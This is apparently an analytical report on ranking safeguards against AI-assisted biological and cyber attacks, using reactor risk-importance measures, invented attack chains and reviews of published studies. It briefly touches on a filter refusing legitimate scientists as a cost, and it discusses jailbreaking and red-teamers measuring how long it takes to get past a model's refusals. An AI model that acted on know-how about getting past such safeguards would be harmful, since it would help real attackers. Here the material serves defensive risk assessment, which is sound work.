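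Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* gives the original form of Birnbaum's measure, the partial derivative of the system's reliability with respect to one component's reliability. When components fail independently, the system's reliability is linear in each component's reliability, so the derivative equals R(1) − R(0), where R(1) is the system's reliability if the component is certain to work and R(0) is its reliability if the component is certain to fail.

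The two "worth" measures come from *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983). The paper proposed risk reduction worth for deciding which plant features to improve, and risk achievement worth for deciding which ones most need to be kept in good order. According to the NRC's glossary, analysts may express either measure as a difference instead of a ratio.

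For the invented attack, the values per attempt are:

| Event | Birnbaum | Fussell–Vesely | Risk reduction worth | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning succeeds | 0.0038 | 100% | Infinite | 2 |
| Route A to materials works | 0.009 | 47% | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Route B to materials works | 0.009 | 47% | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Production succeeds | 0.038 | 100% | Infinite | 20 |
| Release succeeds | 0.0048 | 100% | Infinite | 2.5 |

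The Birnbaum value for production, for example, is the chance that the other three stages all succeed: 0.5 × 0.19 × 0.4 = 0.038. The 5% chance that production itself succeeds doesn't enter the calculation. Production ranks first because the other stages are more likely to succeed.

Fussell–Vesely importance and risk reduction worth give planning, production and release the same score, because a perfect safeguard at any of them would rule out the attack. Each route to materials scores lower because closing it leaves the other open. Some analysts instead calculate Fussell–Vesely importance as the share of the total probability that comes from cut sets containing the event, which gives 53% for route A. That share includes cases in which both routes work, which closing route A alone would not prevent.

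Risk achievement worth is an upper bound on how much AI could increase the risk by helping with one stage. Perfect help with production would multiply the risk by 20, while perfect help with planning would only double it.

Reactor operators have used cut-offs to sort components into categories. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed the practice. Under one rule it quoted, a component was highly significant if its Fussell–Vesely importance was above 0.1, if its risk achievement worth was above 100, or if the first was above 0.005 and the second above 2. Other applications used different numbers, and nobody knew how the choice of numbers related to the chance of core damage. Every event in the table above would count as highly significant under this rule, so the rule doesn't help in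 choosing between the stages of a short chain.

The NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, a guide for plant operators who want to use risk estimates to justify a change, recommends recalculating the risk with the change included, where possible, instead of using importance measures. It accepts importance measures when nobody can say how much the change would affect a component's reliability. A model with only four or six stages is easy to recalculate, and an importance measure can't supply a missing estimate of a safeguard's effect on a stage.

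### Safeguards in combination

The NRC's guide also cautions that a ranking of single components does not apply to combinations of them. In the invented attack, halving the success rate at planning cuts the risk by 50%, and closing one of the two routes to materials cuts it by 47%. Doing both does not cut it by 97%. The planning measure leaves 50% of the risk and the closed route leaves 53% of that, so about 26% remains and the combined reduction is 74%. For any number of safeguards at different stages:

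combined reduction = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₙ)

The planning measure halves whatever risk remains when it is adopted, so it prevents 19 expected deaths a year if it comes first but only ten once the route is closed. The order in which a government adopts the two measures changes how many deaths each appears to prevent, but with both in place, expected deaths are ten a year regardless of the order.

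Safeguards against alternative routes work in the opposite way. Closing route A prevents 18 deaths a year and leaves 20. Closing route B as well then prevents all 20. The difference is larger when the routes are easier. If each had a 0.9 probability of working, expected deaths would be 198 a year. Closing either route alone would prevent only 18 of them, or 9%, so an analyst who scored the two closures separately might reject both, even though together they would prevent all 198.

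The ACRS gave the same warning about reactors, where components that matter little individually can matter a great deal as a group. Some plant operators had used Top Event Prevention Analysis instead of importance measures. This method looks for sets of working equipment that would be enough to prevent an accident. A defender could similarly list the combinations of safeguards that break every cut set and then compare their costs. Ten safeguards make only 1,023 possible combinations, so a computer can recalculate the risk for all of them.

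### Preventing attacks and reducing deaths

A faster medical response does not make an attack less likely to succeed, so it does not change the probability at the top of the fault tree. It can still rank highly if the analyst measures risk in deaths.

In the earlier version of the example, a successful attack causes 4,000 deaths if doctors notice the outbreak early and 16,000 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The table compares the other safeguards with a response measure that would halve both death tolls.

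| Safeguard | Yearly chance of a successful attack | Yearly chance of more than 10,000 deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | 0.19% | 38 |
| Halve success at planning | 0.19% | 0.095% | 19 |
| Close one route to materials | 0.20% | 0.10% | 20 |
| Halve deaths per attack | 0.38% | 0% | 19 |
| All three | 0.10% | 0% | 5 |

The response measure reduces expected deaths exactly as much as the planning measure, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a successful attack. It also doesn't reduce the chance of exceeding California's threshold of 50 deaths, since even the smaller toll is 2,000. If the threshold is 10,000 deaths, however, it beats both of the other measures because it lowers the larger toll to 8,000. The table shows a zero chance of reaching that threshold only because the model has two possible tolls. A model with a full range of tolls would show a smaller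 benefit.

Paté-Cornell recommends keeping the decision-maker's preferences out of the risk estimate and using them only when choosing what to do. The choice between these columns depends on such preferences, so an analyst who reports only one has made that choice for the decision-maker.

### Cost, side effects and coverage

The simplest way to include cost is to divide it by the expected deaths prevented. The costs below are invented.

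| Safeguard | Cost per year | Expected deaths prevented per year | Cost per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close one route to materials | $9 million | 18 | $0.5 million |
| Lower success at production from 5% to 4% | $7.6 million | 7.6 | $1 million |
| Halve success at planning | $38 million | 19 | $2 million |
| Halve deaths per attack | $57 million | 19 | $3 million |

The planning measure prevents more than twice as many deaths as the production measure but is worse value.

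A government that would pay up to $2.5 million to prevent one expected death should buy only the first two safeguards in this table, although the third also appears to be within that limit. Closing the route leaves 20 expected deaths a year. The production measure then prevents four of them, at $1.9 million each, and leaves 16. The planning measure would prevent eight of those, but at $4.75 million each. The analyst therefore has to update the baseline after each purchase. The NRC's guide calls for similar bookkeeping by plant operators when earlier changes are not yet in their risk model.

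Safeguards also affect people who are not attackers. The NRC tells operators to check for harms that the model leaves out, such as extra work for the staff who run the plant. For an AI system, an equivalent harm might be a filter refusing questions from legitimate scientists. If the planning measure caused $38 million a year in lost research, its cost per death prevented would double to $4 million, and it would fall from third place to fourth.

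A faster medical response would also help in natural epidemics, a benefit that a model of deliberate attacks alone leaves out. If it prevented another 19 expected deaths a year in those epidemics, its cost would fall to $1.5 million per death prevented, and it would rank above the planning measure even if that measure did no harm to research.

A safeguard's value also depends on how many scenarios it covers. The proportional rule applies within one chain, but the total risk is the sum over many chains. In Righetti's model of lone attackers with AI help, graduates account for about 61% of the risk and specialists for 21%. Halving graduates' chance of laboratory success would cut the total by about 30%, and doing the same for specialists would cut it by about 10%. Halving the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic would cut the total by 50%, because every group's chain includes that step.

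Safeguards on the AI itself can't remove more than the risk AI adds. In the earlier invented comparison, AI raised expected deaths from 38 to 150 a year. Perfect refusals would prevent the additional 112 deaths, while a measure at one of the physical stages could also reduce the original 38. But one AI capability may contribute to many scenarios, and Murray and colleagues suggest that developers can concentrate their safeguards on capabilities that open up a whole set of routes to harm.

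Finally, the ranking has to account for how long each safeguard works. Ignoring interest, a $100 million system costs $10 million a year if it lasts ten years and $50 million a year if it is obsolete after two. One AI system's refusals could lose much of their value as soon as an equally capable system that doesn't refuse becomes available.

### Learning more before spending

Sometimes the best use of a safeguards budget is to gather better information. The NRC's glossary includes a fifth importance measure, uncertainty importance, which shows how much the uncertainty in one input contributes to the uncertainty in the total. It is the Birnbaum importance multiplied by the input's standard deviation, which measures how widely its plausible values are spread. If the standard deviation were ten percentage points for planning and three for production, production would still contribute three times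 as much uncertainty to the total, because its Birnbaum importance is ten times as high.

Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find where more testing would help most. But information helps a decision-maker only if it could change the decision, so the largest source of uncertainty is not necessarily the most useful one to study.

Suppose a government can afford only one of two equally expensive safeguards. Closing a route to materials would prevent 18 deaths a year. A new safeguard at the production stage is equally likely to cut the success rate there by 80%, which would prevent 30.4 deaths a year, or by 10%, which would prevent 3.8. It would prevent 17.1 deaths a year on average, so the government should close the route.

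Suppose a perfect trial could show in advance how well the new safeguard works. There is a 50% chance that the trial would show it works well, in which case the government would buy it. Otherwise, the government would close the route. On average, this would prevent (30.4 + 18) / 2 = 24.2 deaths a year, 6.2 more than the 18 expected without the trial. Decision analysts call this difference the expected value of perfect information, and it is the most that any study of the question could be worth.

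A real trial is worth less because it can give the wrong answer. If it were right 80% of the time, the government would still follow its result, but would prevent an average of 21.5 deaths a year, only 3.5 more than without the trial. If the government left both safeguards out for a year while the trial ran, it would fail to prevent an expected 18 deaths, and would need about five years of better protection to offset that loss. Closing the route in the meantime would avoid the loss, provided the government could switch later without paying twice.

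By contrast, learning the number of attempts per year would not help with this choice, because a change in that number changes the benefit of both safeguards in the same proportion. It would help in deciding whether either safeguard is worth its price.

When an important input is too expensive to measure, a defender can look for an option that doesn't depend on it. Similarly, the NRC's guide suggests that plant operators can design a change so that the main sources of uncertainty don't affect the decision.

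### When to guard the bottleneck

Several writers on AI risk recommend finding the bottleneck in an attack and concentrating safeguards there. Murray and colleagues, for example, list this as one use of a risk model. The importance measures show the conditions under which this advice would work.

The gain from spending a little more at a stage is:

reduction in risk per dollar = Birnbaum importance × fall in the stage's probability per dollar

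Production has ten times the Birnbaum importance of planning, so it is the better place to spend as long as taking one percentage point off its probability costs less than ten times as much as taking one point off planning's. This is clearly true if a point costs the same at every stage. PTC's *Birnbaum Importance Measure*, from the manual for its reliability software, likewise says the ranking is useful when improving each event takes the same effort.

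There is little reason to expect a one-point reduction to cost the same at every stage. Cutting the success rate at production from 5% to 4% means stopping one in five of the attackers who would have succeeded, while cutting it at planning from 50% to 49% means stopping one in 50. If the cost is proportional to the share of attackers a measure has to stop, a one-point reduction costs ten times as much at production, which cancels the bottleneck's advantage. The cost could be even higher, because a stage where 95% of attackers already fail may have no cheap improvements left. PTC describes the same problem in engineering, where a small improvement to a turbine blade is likely to cost much more than a better O-ring, and components generally become more expensive to improve as they get more reliable. The company advises treating importance measures as guides, not fixed rules.

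The location of the bottleneck also depends on how the analyst divides the attack into stages. Suppose production consists of two tasks, each with a 22.4% chance of success given success so far. The chance of completing both is still 5%, so the risk is unchanged. But if the analyst lists them as separate stages, the lowest probability in the chain is now the 19% for materials. Following the advice would then move the money to a different stage, although the attack is the same. The proportional rule doesn't have this problem, since halving the chance of success at either task still halves the risk.

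Other definitions of a bottleneck can also point to different stages. Murray and colleagues contrast their approach with a cyberattack framework by Rodriguez and others (2025), who drew on more than 12,000 incidents. That framework counts any step that takes at least 10% of an attack's total resources as a bottleneck, then measures how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. The resources a step takes may not match its chance of failure, since a step that takes few can still be very likely to fail and one that takes many can be almost certain to succeed. Murray and colleagues prefer to use probabilities, which they think may apply to more kinds of risk.

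The advice is more convincing if "guard" means keeping the stage as hard as it is now, because production has by far the highest risk achievement worth. If AI raised the chance of success at production from 5% to 25%, expected deaths would rise from 38 to 190 a year. A developer with a limited budget for testing new systems would have good reason to check whether they help with production, even if making production harder than it is today would be poor value. At 25%, production would also no longer be the bottleneck, because success at the materials stage would be less likely.

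## What studies comparing safeguards have found

The effect of a real safeguard is usually the hardest number to find, whereas in the invented attack it was known from the start. Some researchers have asked forecasters to estimate it, while others have worked out how to derive it from tests or have assumed a value. Only a handful of studies have done any of this, and their results are hard to compare directly because they count different harms and start from different baselines.

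### Forecasts for two policies

The survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters described earlier also asked about safeguards. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants imagined that AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live virus in the laboratory. They then forecast the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, with and without two policies:

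- **Closed and protected models.** Developers of the most advanced AI keep their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and protect the models against jailbreaking, meaning attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions.
- **Screening.** Major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

| Condition | Median expert's yearly probability |
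|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts, neither policy | 1.25% |
| AI enables half of non-experts, both policies | 0.4% |

Together, the policies cut the forecast risk by 68%, removing 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points (89%) that AI had added. Because each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, this would prevent at least 850 expected deaths a year. The policies also brought the risk close to the baseline when AI had enabled only 10% of non-experts.

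The institute's written findings estimate only the combined effect of the two policies, so either policy could be the more effective one. If closed and protected models alone would lower the risk from 1.25% to 0.5%, a cut of 60%, screening would have to remove only a fifth of the remaining risk to reach 0.4%. If they would lower it only to 0.8%, a cut of 36%, screening would have to remove half of the remaining risk. A government that could pass only one of the two laws would reduce the risk more by passing the AI law in the first case and the screening law in the second.

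Screening also applies to attackers who don't use AI, so two highly effective policies should have brought the risk below the 0.3% baseline. The median forecast stayed slightly above the baseline, so the experts apparently expected some of the AI help to get past these policies.

All of these numbers are forecasts, and nobody has observed the policies reducing the risk. The forecasts also start from an imagined scenario that is far from the result of the 2025 laboratory trial, in which 5.2% of novices with AI completed the core tasks. Parry and colleagues offer only a loose check. Their forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold advantage from AI. This supports the survey's forecast that risk would increase, but not the size of the increase, and it is not evidence about the effect of the two policies.

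### How delay reduces risk

A developer can test its own safeguards by paying people to try to get past them and measuring how many hours it takes. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to convert those hours into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below a stated limit. The one in the paper concerns a hypothetical AI company and an attacker with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who works on an attack for more than two weeks.

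The conversion relies on the fact that people give up. If safeguards make each piece of work take longer, more people will stop before they succeed. The calculation has five steps:

1. Experts estimate how long people would keep trying, and how the chance of success without AI grows with the time spent.
2. Using tests of the AI without its safeguards, experts draw a second success curve for people who have that AI.
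3. Paid testers try to get the protected AI to answer a representative set of harmful requests. The developer records how long they take and adds time for any account bans they would have received.
4. The developer stretches the second curve by this extra time, which gives a third curve for the protected AI.
5. The developer averages each curve over the times people would keep trying, then multiplies by the number of attempts a year and the harm per success.

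In symbols, the risk in each case is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the harm per success, p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how long people would keep trying. If E is the extra time that safeguards add to work that would otherwise take time t, then

p(t + E) with the protected AI = p(t) with the unprotected AI

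The uplift is the risk with the protected AI minus the risk with no AI. The paper's formula for the no-AI case contains the success curve for the unprotected AI. This looks like a misprint, because the paper defines a separate curve for the no-AI case.

The example below is invented. It assumes two attempts a year, 10,000 deaths per successful attempt, and safeguards that double the time all the work takes.

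| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success with no AI | Success with unprotected AI | Success with protected AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 4 months | 30% | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 15% | 6% |
| Average | | 0.8% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 160 | 660 | 180 |

Someone who gives up after four months gets only as far with the protected AI as they would in two months with the unprotected one, so their chance of success falls from 4% to 1%. The safeguards don't make any task impossible, but they cut the deaths that AI adds from 500 a year to 20.

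The result depends heavily on whether the delay keeps growing. If the safeguards instead delayed each person by one month in total, the success rates with the protected AI would be 0%, 2.5% and 14%. Expected deaths would be 430 a year, and more than half of the added deaths would remain. Both kinds of safeguard use up one month of a two-month attempt, so a developer that stopped testing after two months couldn't tell them apart. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuing the tests for as long as the AI is in use, partly to give testers months to look for weaknesses.

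The model is also unrealistic for very strong safeguards, because it assumes that people keep making the same requests however long the answers take. If the delay were long enough, the formula would give users of the protected AI a lower chance of success than people with no AI. Users can go back to working without AI, so an analyst should never let the third curve (protected AI) fall below the first (no AI).

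In this model, the number of attempts and the harm per successful attack are fixed, so safeguards reduce harm only by making attempts fail. If delays also discouraged people from starting, the benefit would be larger than the model shows. However, fixing the number of attempts leaves out people who try only because AI exists, and they contribute a large part of the added risk in Righetti's model. The calculation also omits AI help that makes an attack deadlier, because the harm per success doesn't change.

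Clymer and colleagues suggest representing society's own protections in the same equation, as a lower D or a lower chance of success. In the invented example, halving the deaths per attack would reduce the total with the unprotected AI from 660 to 330. This reduction is smaller than the one from the doubled working time, but halving the deaths per attack would also halve the 160 deaths a year expected without AI, which no restriction on AI could prevent.

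The model can also show how quickly a developer has to repair a failure. In one simulation with example values, the safeguards suddenly stopped working, but the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attacks take time to prepare. A one-month deadline for the developer to respond would be strict enough in that case, but too long for any attack that someone could complete in a few days.

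Clymer and colleagues call this a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and they don't apply it to a real product. The model does show that a developer would have to measure how the delay grows with the amount of work and how long attackers would keep trying. Testers can measure the delay, but experts still have to estimate how long attackers would persist.

### Where AI helps in a cyberattack

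The largest set of published models covers cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied SaferAI's six-step method to nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five expert roles, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

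With the best AI of October 2025, expected annual damage was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in phishing. It fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage.

The two decreases probably shouldn't reassure defenders. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but they also gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had. When a quantity is skewed, changing the range in this way is enough to lower the average. In the earlier example, a quantity equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100 had an average of 37. An expert who thinks AI changes nothing, but who describes that quantity as "10, give or take a little", cuts the average by almost three-quarters.

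To find out where AI helped most, Murray and colleagues used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit between factors that act together. Their models multiply the factors, and they apply the method to logarithms, so it reduces to a simple formula. If AI multiplies factor i by mᵢ, then

share of factor i = ln mᵢ / (|ln m₁| + |ln m₂| + … + |ln mₙ|)

In the earlier invented example, AI multiplied the number of actors by 1.5, attempts per actor by 1.2, the chance of success by 2 and the deaths per success by 1.1. The shares are about 29%, 13%, 50% and 7%, respectively.

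None of these four factors was consistently the most important across the nine scenarios, although the number of attempts per actor never ranked first. Of the steps that determine the chance of success, AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code and carrying out the final damaging act, according to the paper's summary. The detailed results also include moving between machines and gaining higher access rights. The pattern varied a great deal between scenarios. Getting into the network was among the steps AI helped most in some, but in others the estimated chance of getting in went down.

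These shares are useful for ranking safeguards that take away AI's help. In the invented example, removing AI's boost to the chance of success would halve the risk, while removing its boost to the number of attempts per actor would cut the risk by only 17%. The shares are a poor guide for a company defending its own network, because halving attackers' chance of success at a step where AI gives no help would still halve the company's risk. The shares also add up to 100% in each scenario whether AI raised the damage by 10% or multiplied it by ten, so a large share doesn't always mean a large effect.

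In the paired ransomware scenarios, the models showed many more attackers targeting small companies and many more successful attacks on them, but only modest changes for large companies. Small companies may therefore need the extra protection more. The results for the paired infrastructure scenarios were less consistent, as more attackers moved to large facilities but successful attacks rose faster at small ones.

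The simulated experts probably understated the overall increase. Where the team could compare them with human experts, their probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70% lower. The human experts estimated a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger. Underestimating quantities would also distort the shares, because it makes AI's effect on the number and size of attacks look smaller relative to its effect on the chance of success.

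Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, so the nine models include no safeguards on the AI. The models' results are best read as the added harm that such safeguards would have to prevent.

### What different ways of releasing a model would have to achieve

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues add the missing factor for access. They calculate the harm AI would add if anyone could use it through the developer's service, then multiply by a number for the way the developer actually releases it:

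AI-added harm = release multiplier × AI-added harm under public access

Public access has a multiplier of 1 by definition. Limiting access to vetted users or the developer's own staff lowers the multiplier. Releasing the weights for anyone to download can raise it above 1, because people can then copy the model, modify it and remove its protections.

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. They represent the AI with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten trials. They estimate that public access to AI at this level would add $67.9 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. They compare each option with a reference value of $1 billion a year.

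| Way of releasing the model | AI-added harm compared with $1 billion a year |
|---|---|
| Public access | Far above |
| Wide access with ordinary strong safeguards | Above |
| Vetted users only | Below on central values, but sensitive to the assumptions |
| Internal use only | Clearly below |

To keep the harm below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut it to about 1.5% of its level under public access, which is $67.9 billion. A limit of $500 million would require cutting it to 0.74% of that level.

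The order of the rows is an assumption. Anterola and colleagues describe the multipliers as "uncited author priors", meaning their own starting guesses, and say that a real audit would need measurements, including how often vetting lets the wrong people through, how often misuse gets past monitoring, and how well the developer protects the weights from theft. The calculation shows how large a reduction vetting would have to achieve, which an auditor could compare with such measurements.

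The required reduction is uncertain because every dollar figure in the model is proportional to the worldwide cost of cybercrime, which has a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. At the low end, public access would add $13.6 billion a year, and vetting would have to reduce this to 7.4% of that amount. At the high end, public access would add $136 billion a year, and vetting would have to reduce this to 0.74%. The amount added by public access exceeds the reference value throughout the range, so Anterola and colleagues limit their strong claims to that result.

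The $67.9 billion also leaves out any benefit from AI that helps defenders. About 73% of the total comes from common, low-skill attacks such as phishing, where the authors think defensive AI is most mature. If defences prevented half of the added harm from these attacks, the total would fall to $43.1 billion. If they prevented all of it, $18.25 billion would remain, and vetted access would have to reduce that to about 5.5%.

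Vetting probably works better against some attackers than others, and the paper's general formula allows a different multiplier for each type of attack. Suppose vetting cut the harm from low-skill attacks to 0.5% of its level under public access, but the harm from sophisticated attacks only to 5%. The added harm would be $0.25 billion from low-skill attacks and $0.91 billion from sophisticated ones. The total of $1.16 billion would exceed the reference value, and most of it would come from sophisticated attacks, which accounted for only 27% of the harm under public access. A test of vetting that used only amateurs would not show how much harm from sophisticated attacks remained.

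The reference value comes from the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53. That threshold applies to a single incident, while the model adds up a year of harm, most of it from a very large number of small crimes. A result above $1 billion therefore doesn't show that any catastrophe would occur. The comparison is even less informative about mass casualties, because the model doesn't count them.

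### Which attackers an extra step stops

The studies so far compare changes in the amount of risk. A safeguard can also change who the remaining risk comes from. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson built a simple model of this for biological attacks in *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), asking whether the greater danger comes from the many people with few resources or the few powerful actors.

In one model, an actor must get through N steps between forming the intention and causing a biological event. The chance of getting through each step follows an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off for powerful ones. The number of actors follows a power law, so weak actors far outnumber powerful ones.

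An invented example with two groups shows how these assumptions interact. In it, 10,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance of completing each step, ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone tries once. The expected number of successes in a group is the number of actors times the chance that one actor completes all N steps, which is the chance per step raised to the power N.

| Steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by powerful actors | Share from powerful actors |
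|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.13 | 4.8 | 97% |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 | 65% |
| 4 | 16 | 6.6 | 29% |
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 | 8% |

This matches the pattern Sandberg and Nelson found. If an event requires a long chain of steps, a powerful actor is the more likely cause, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weak actors can quickly become the more likely cause. In the example, there are 1,000 times as many weak actors, and powerful actors are 4.5 times as likely to get through each step, so the two groups are equally likely to be the cause when 4.5ᴺ = 1,000, where N is the number of steps, or at about 4.6 steps.

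Adding a step therefore reduces risk more when the chain is short. Going from three steps to four cuts total risk by 74%, but going from seven to eight cuts it by only 12%, because most actors who get that far are powerful and will probably get through the extra step. Within each group, halving the chance of success at any stage still halves the risk. But a new barrier stops 80% of the weak actors who reach it and only 10% of the powerful ones, so its overall effect depends on the mix of actors who reach it.

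AI can have the same effect as shortening the chain by making steps easier. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, use this argument to call for stricter regulation of ESM3, an AI model that designs proteins. They judge that it could make four of seven steps easier but don't estimate by how much, and the added risk depends heavily on that amount. If AI doubled weak actors' chance at four of the seven steps in the example, their expected successes would rise sixteenfold, from 0.13 to about 2. This is the same increase as removing 1.7 steps, not four, and powerful actors would still account for most of the risk.

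The calculation also changes if the steps are not equally hard. Sandberg and Nelson found that actors are then limited mainly by the most difficult step. Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that a late stage of testing is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the earlier steps. He thinks that neither AI nor new biotechnology makes this stage easier, and that only well-resourced actors could therefore cause a global catastrophe. In the three-step example, if weak actors had a one-in-a-million chance of completing one of the steps, their expected successes would fall from 80 to 0.0004.

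Montague concludes that governments should rely on intelligence work to find large secret programmes and put less effort into controlling what ordinary researchers can access. His estimate of the difficulty is theoretical and covers only newly designed agents that could spread across the world, so it gives little reassurance about smaller attacks, including many that would exceed California's threshold of 50 casualties. He also says Sandberg and Nelson found that weak actors make up most of the danger, but in their model this is true only when an attack requires few enough steps.

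### Where the studies agree and why they differ

No two of these studies rank the same list of safeguards, and none measures how much a safeguard reduced actual harm. The table lists the source of each study's information about safeguards.

| Study | Source of the safeguard's effect | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts' forecasts | Chance of an epidemic with over 100,000 deaths |
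| Clymer and colleagues | Testers' time, in a hypothetical case | Any harm the analyst chooses |
| Murray and colleagues | None, since attackers have full access | Dollars per year |
| Anterola and colleagues | Assumed multipliers | Dollars per year |
| Sandberg and Nelson | Number and difficulty of steps | Which actors cause an event |

The survey and the release comparison seem to disagree about whether AI safeguards are good enough. The experts thought two policies would almost cancel out the risk from AI, while Anterola and colleagues conclude that ordinary strong safeguards fall short. Much of this difference comes from the standard each uses. The policies in the survey leave about 11% of the risk that AI added, and this remainder is small compared with the baseline risk of 0.3%. If a safeguard left the same proportion of the $67.9 billion, about $7 billion a year would remain, which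 is seven times the reference value.

The studies also imply very different limits on what restricting AI can achieve. In the survey's scenario, AI accounts for 76% of the total risk, so perfect restrictions could remove about three-quarters of it. In the release comparison, AI adds $67.9 billion to a baseline of $500 billion, so even keeping the model entirely private would remove only 12% of the total. Making all cybercrime 12% less damaging would achieve the same reduction. Analysts who consider only the harm AI adds will overlook that option, because most of its benefit would come from attacks that don't involve AI.

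The studies agree more that help from AI shifts the risk towards less capable attackers. In Sandberg and Nelson's model, this shift happens as the chain gets shorter. In Righetti's model, the specialists' share of the risk falls from 74% to 21% once AI helps everyone. The release comparison also attributes most of the added harm to low-skill attacks. If this is right, safeguards that stop only beginners become more valuable as AI improves.

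The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the agreement between three results suggests. Anterola and colleagues say the large share of low-skill attacks in their model is a modelling choice rather than an independent finding. Murray and colleagues found no consistent relationship between attackers' skill and how much AI raised the risk, although their simulated experts may have missed one. For biological attacks, the conclusion depends on whether some step remains too difficult for people with few resources. If it does, restricting ordinary users' access to AI would do little to prevent the largest attacks, and a government would gain more from watching well-funded programmes. Better estimates of the easier steps would not settle whether such a step exists.

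## Attackers who respond to safeguards

Changing one stage of a tree and leaving the rest alone works well enough for a reactor, because a valve does not watch the inspector. A person planning an attack may find out which route the defenders have blocked and take another. The argument that trees made for machines mislead about people runs as follows:

1. When an analyst adds a safeguard to a tree, the probabilities it doesn't act on stay the same.
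2. That is roughly right for machines, since one pump does not become more likely to fail because engineers have improved another.
3. In a model of an attack, some branches are choices, such as which route to take.
4. Attackers make those choices using what they know about the defences, and prefer the route most likely to get them what they want.
5. A new safeguard therefore changes the probabilities of the choices too, and an analyst who leaves them alone will miscalculate its benefit.

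Most of the disagreement is about the fourth step, which requires that attackers can see the safeguard, understand what it does and have an alternative. Some models of AI misuse also hold attackers' behaviour fixed. For example, Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts constant.

### Two routes again

The invented four-stage attack has two routes to materials, each with a 10% chance of working. The table shows expected deaths per year for three kinds of attacker.

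| Safeguard | Tries both routes | Tries one, chosen blindly | Tries one, chosen after seeing the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 20 | 20 |
| Close route A | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Halve success at production | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Close both routes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 47% cut from closing route A depends on attackers trying both routes. If they have time for only one and can see that A is closed, they all use B, which works equally well, and the closure doesn't reduce the risk. An event tree that gives each route a fixed 50% chance of being chosen produces the middle column, so it would show the closure halving the risk.

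One route may work better than the other. If B worked only 4% of the time, informed attackers would all use A, and closing A would cut expected deaths from 20 to eight. Making A harder would help only until its success rate also fell to 4%. Further spending on A would be wasted unless the defender also made B harder.

Halving the chance of success at production keeps its full effect in every column because both routes pass through that stage. The possibility that attackers will switch routes is therefore a reason to prefer safeguards at stages they can't avoid. But an attacker might also switch to a different kind of attack, which a tree of a single attack can't show.

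### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had to confront this problem after a 2004 presidential directive ordered it to assess the threat of biological weapons regularly. According to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), DHS considered three methods and chose one based mainly on event trees. It credited nuclear reactor safety studies as the basis for its model. Slides that DHS released (2008) show that its contractor, Battelle, considered the translation from reactor accidents to bioterrorism "in general straightforward".

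The Department of Homeland Security's model of biological threats was an event tree with 17 stages. Twelve were decisions by the attackers, such as which of 28 biological agents to use, and five were chances to detect or stop the attack, according to the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008). Experts supplied a probability for every outcome, and the model treated every stage, including the attackers' decisions, as a random event. Its main product was a ranking of the 28 agents by expected deaths.

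A National Research Council committee, which reviewed this work at DHS's request, objected that experts had to predict attackers' choices before the analysis began. It thought that for decisions this complex, the analysis should produce the probability of each choice. For example, if scientists discovered that one agent was far more harmful than they had believed, the model's estimate of deaths would rise, but its probability that attackers would choose that agent would stay the same.

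The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) recommended that DHS add models of intelligent adversaries to its event trees. The report still described event trees as useful for showing where uncertainty was high or where a new defence might matter most, but it advised against basing any decision on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults in it.

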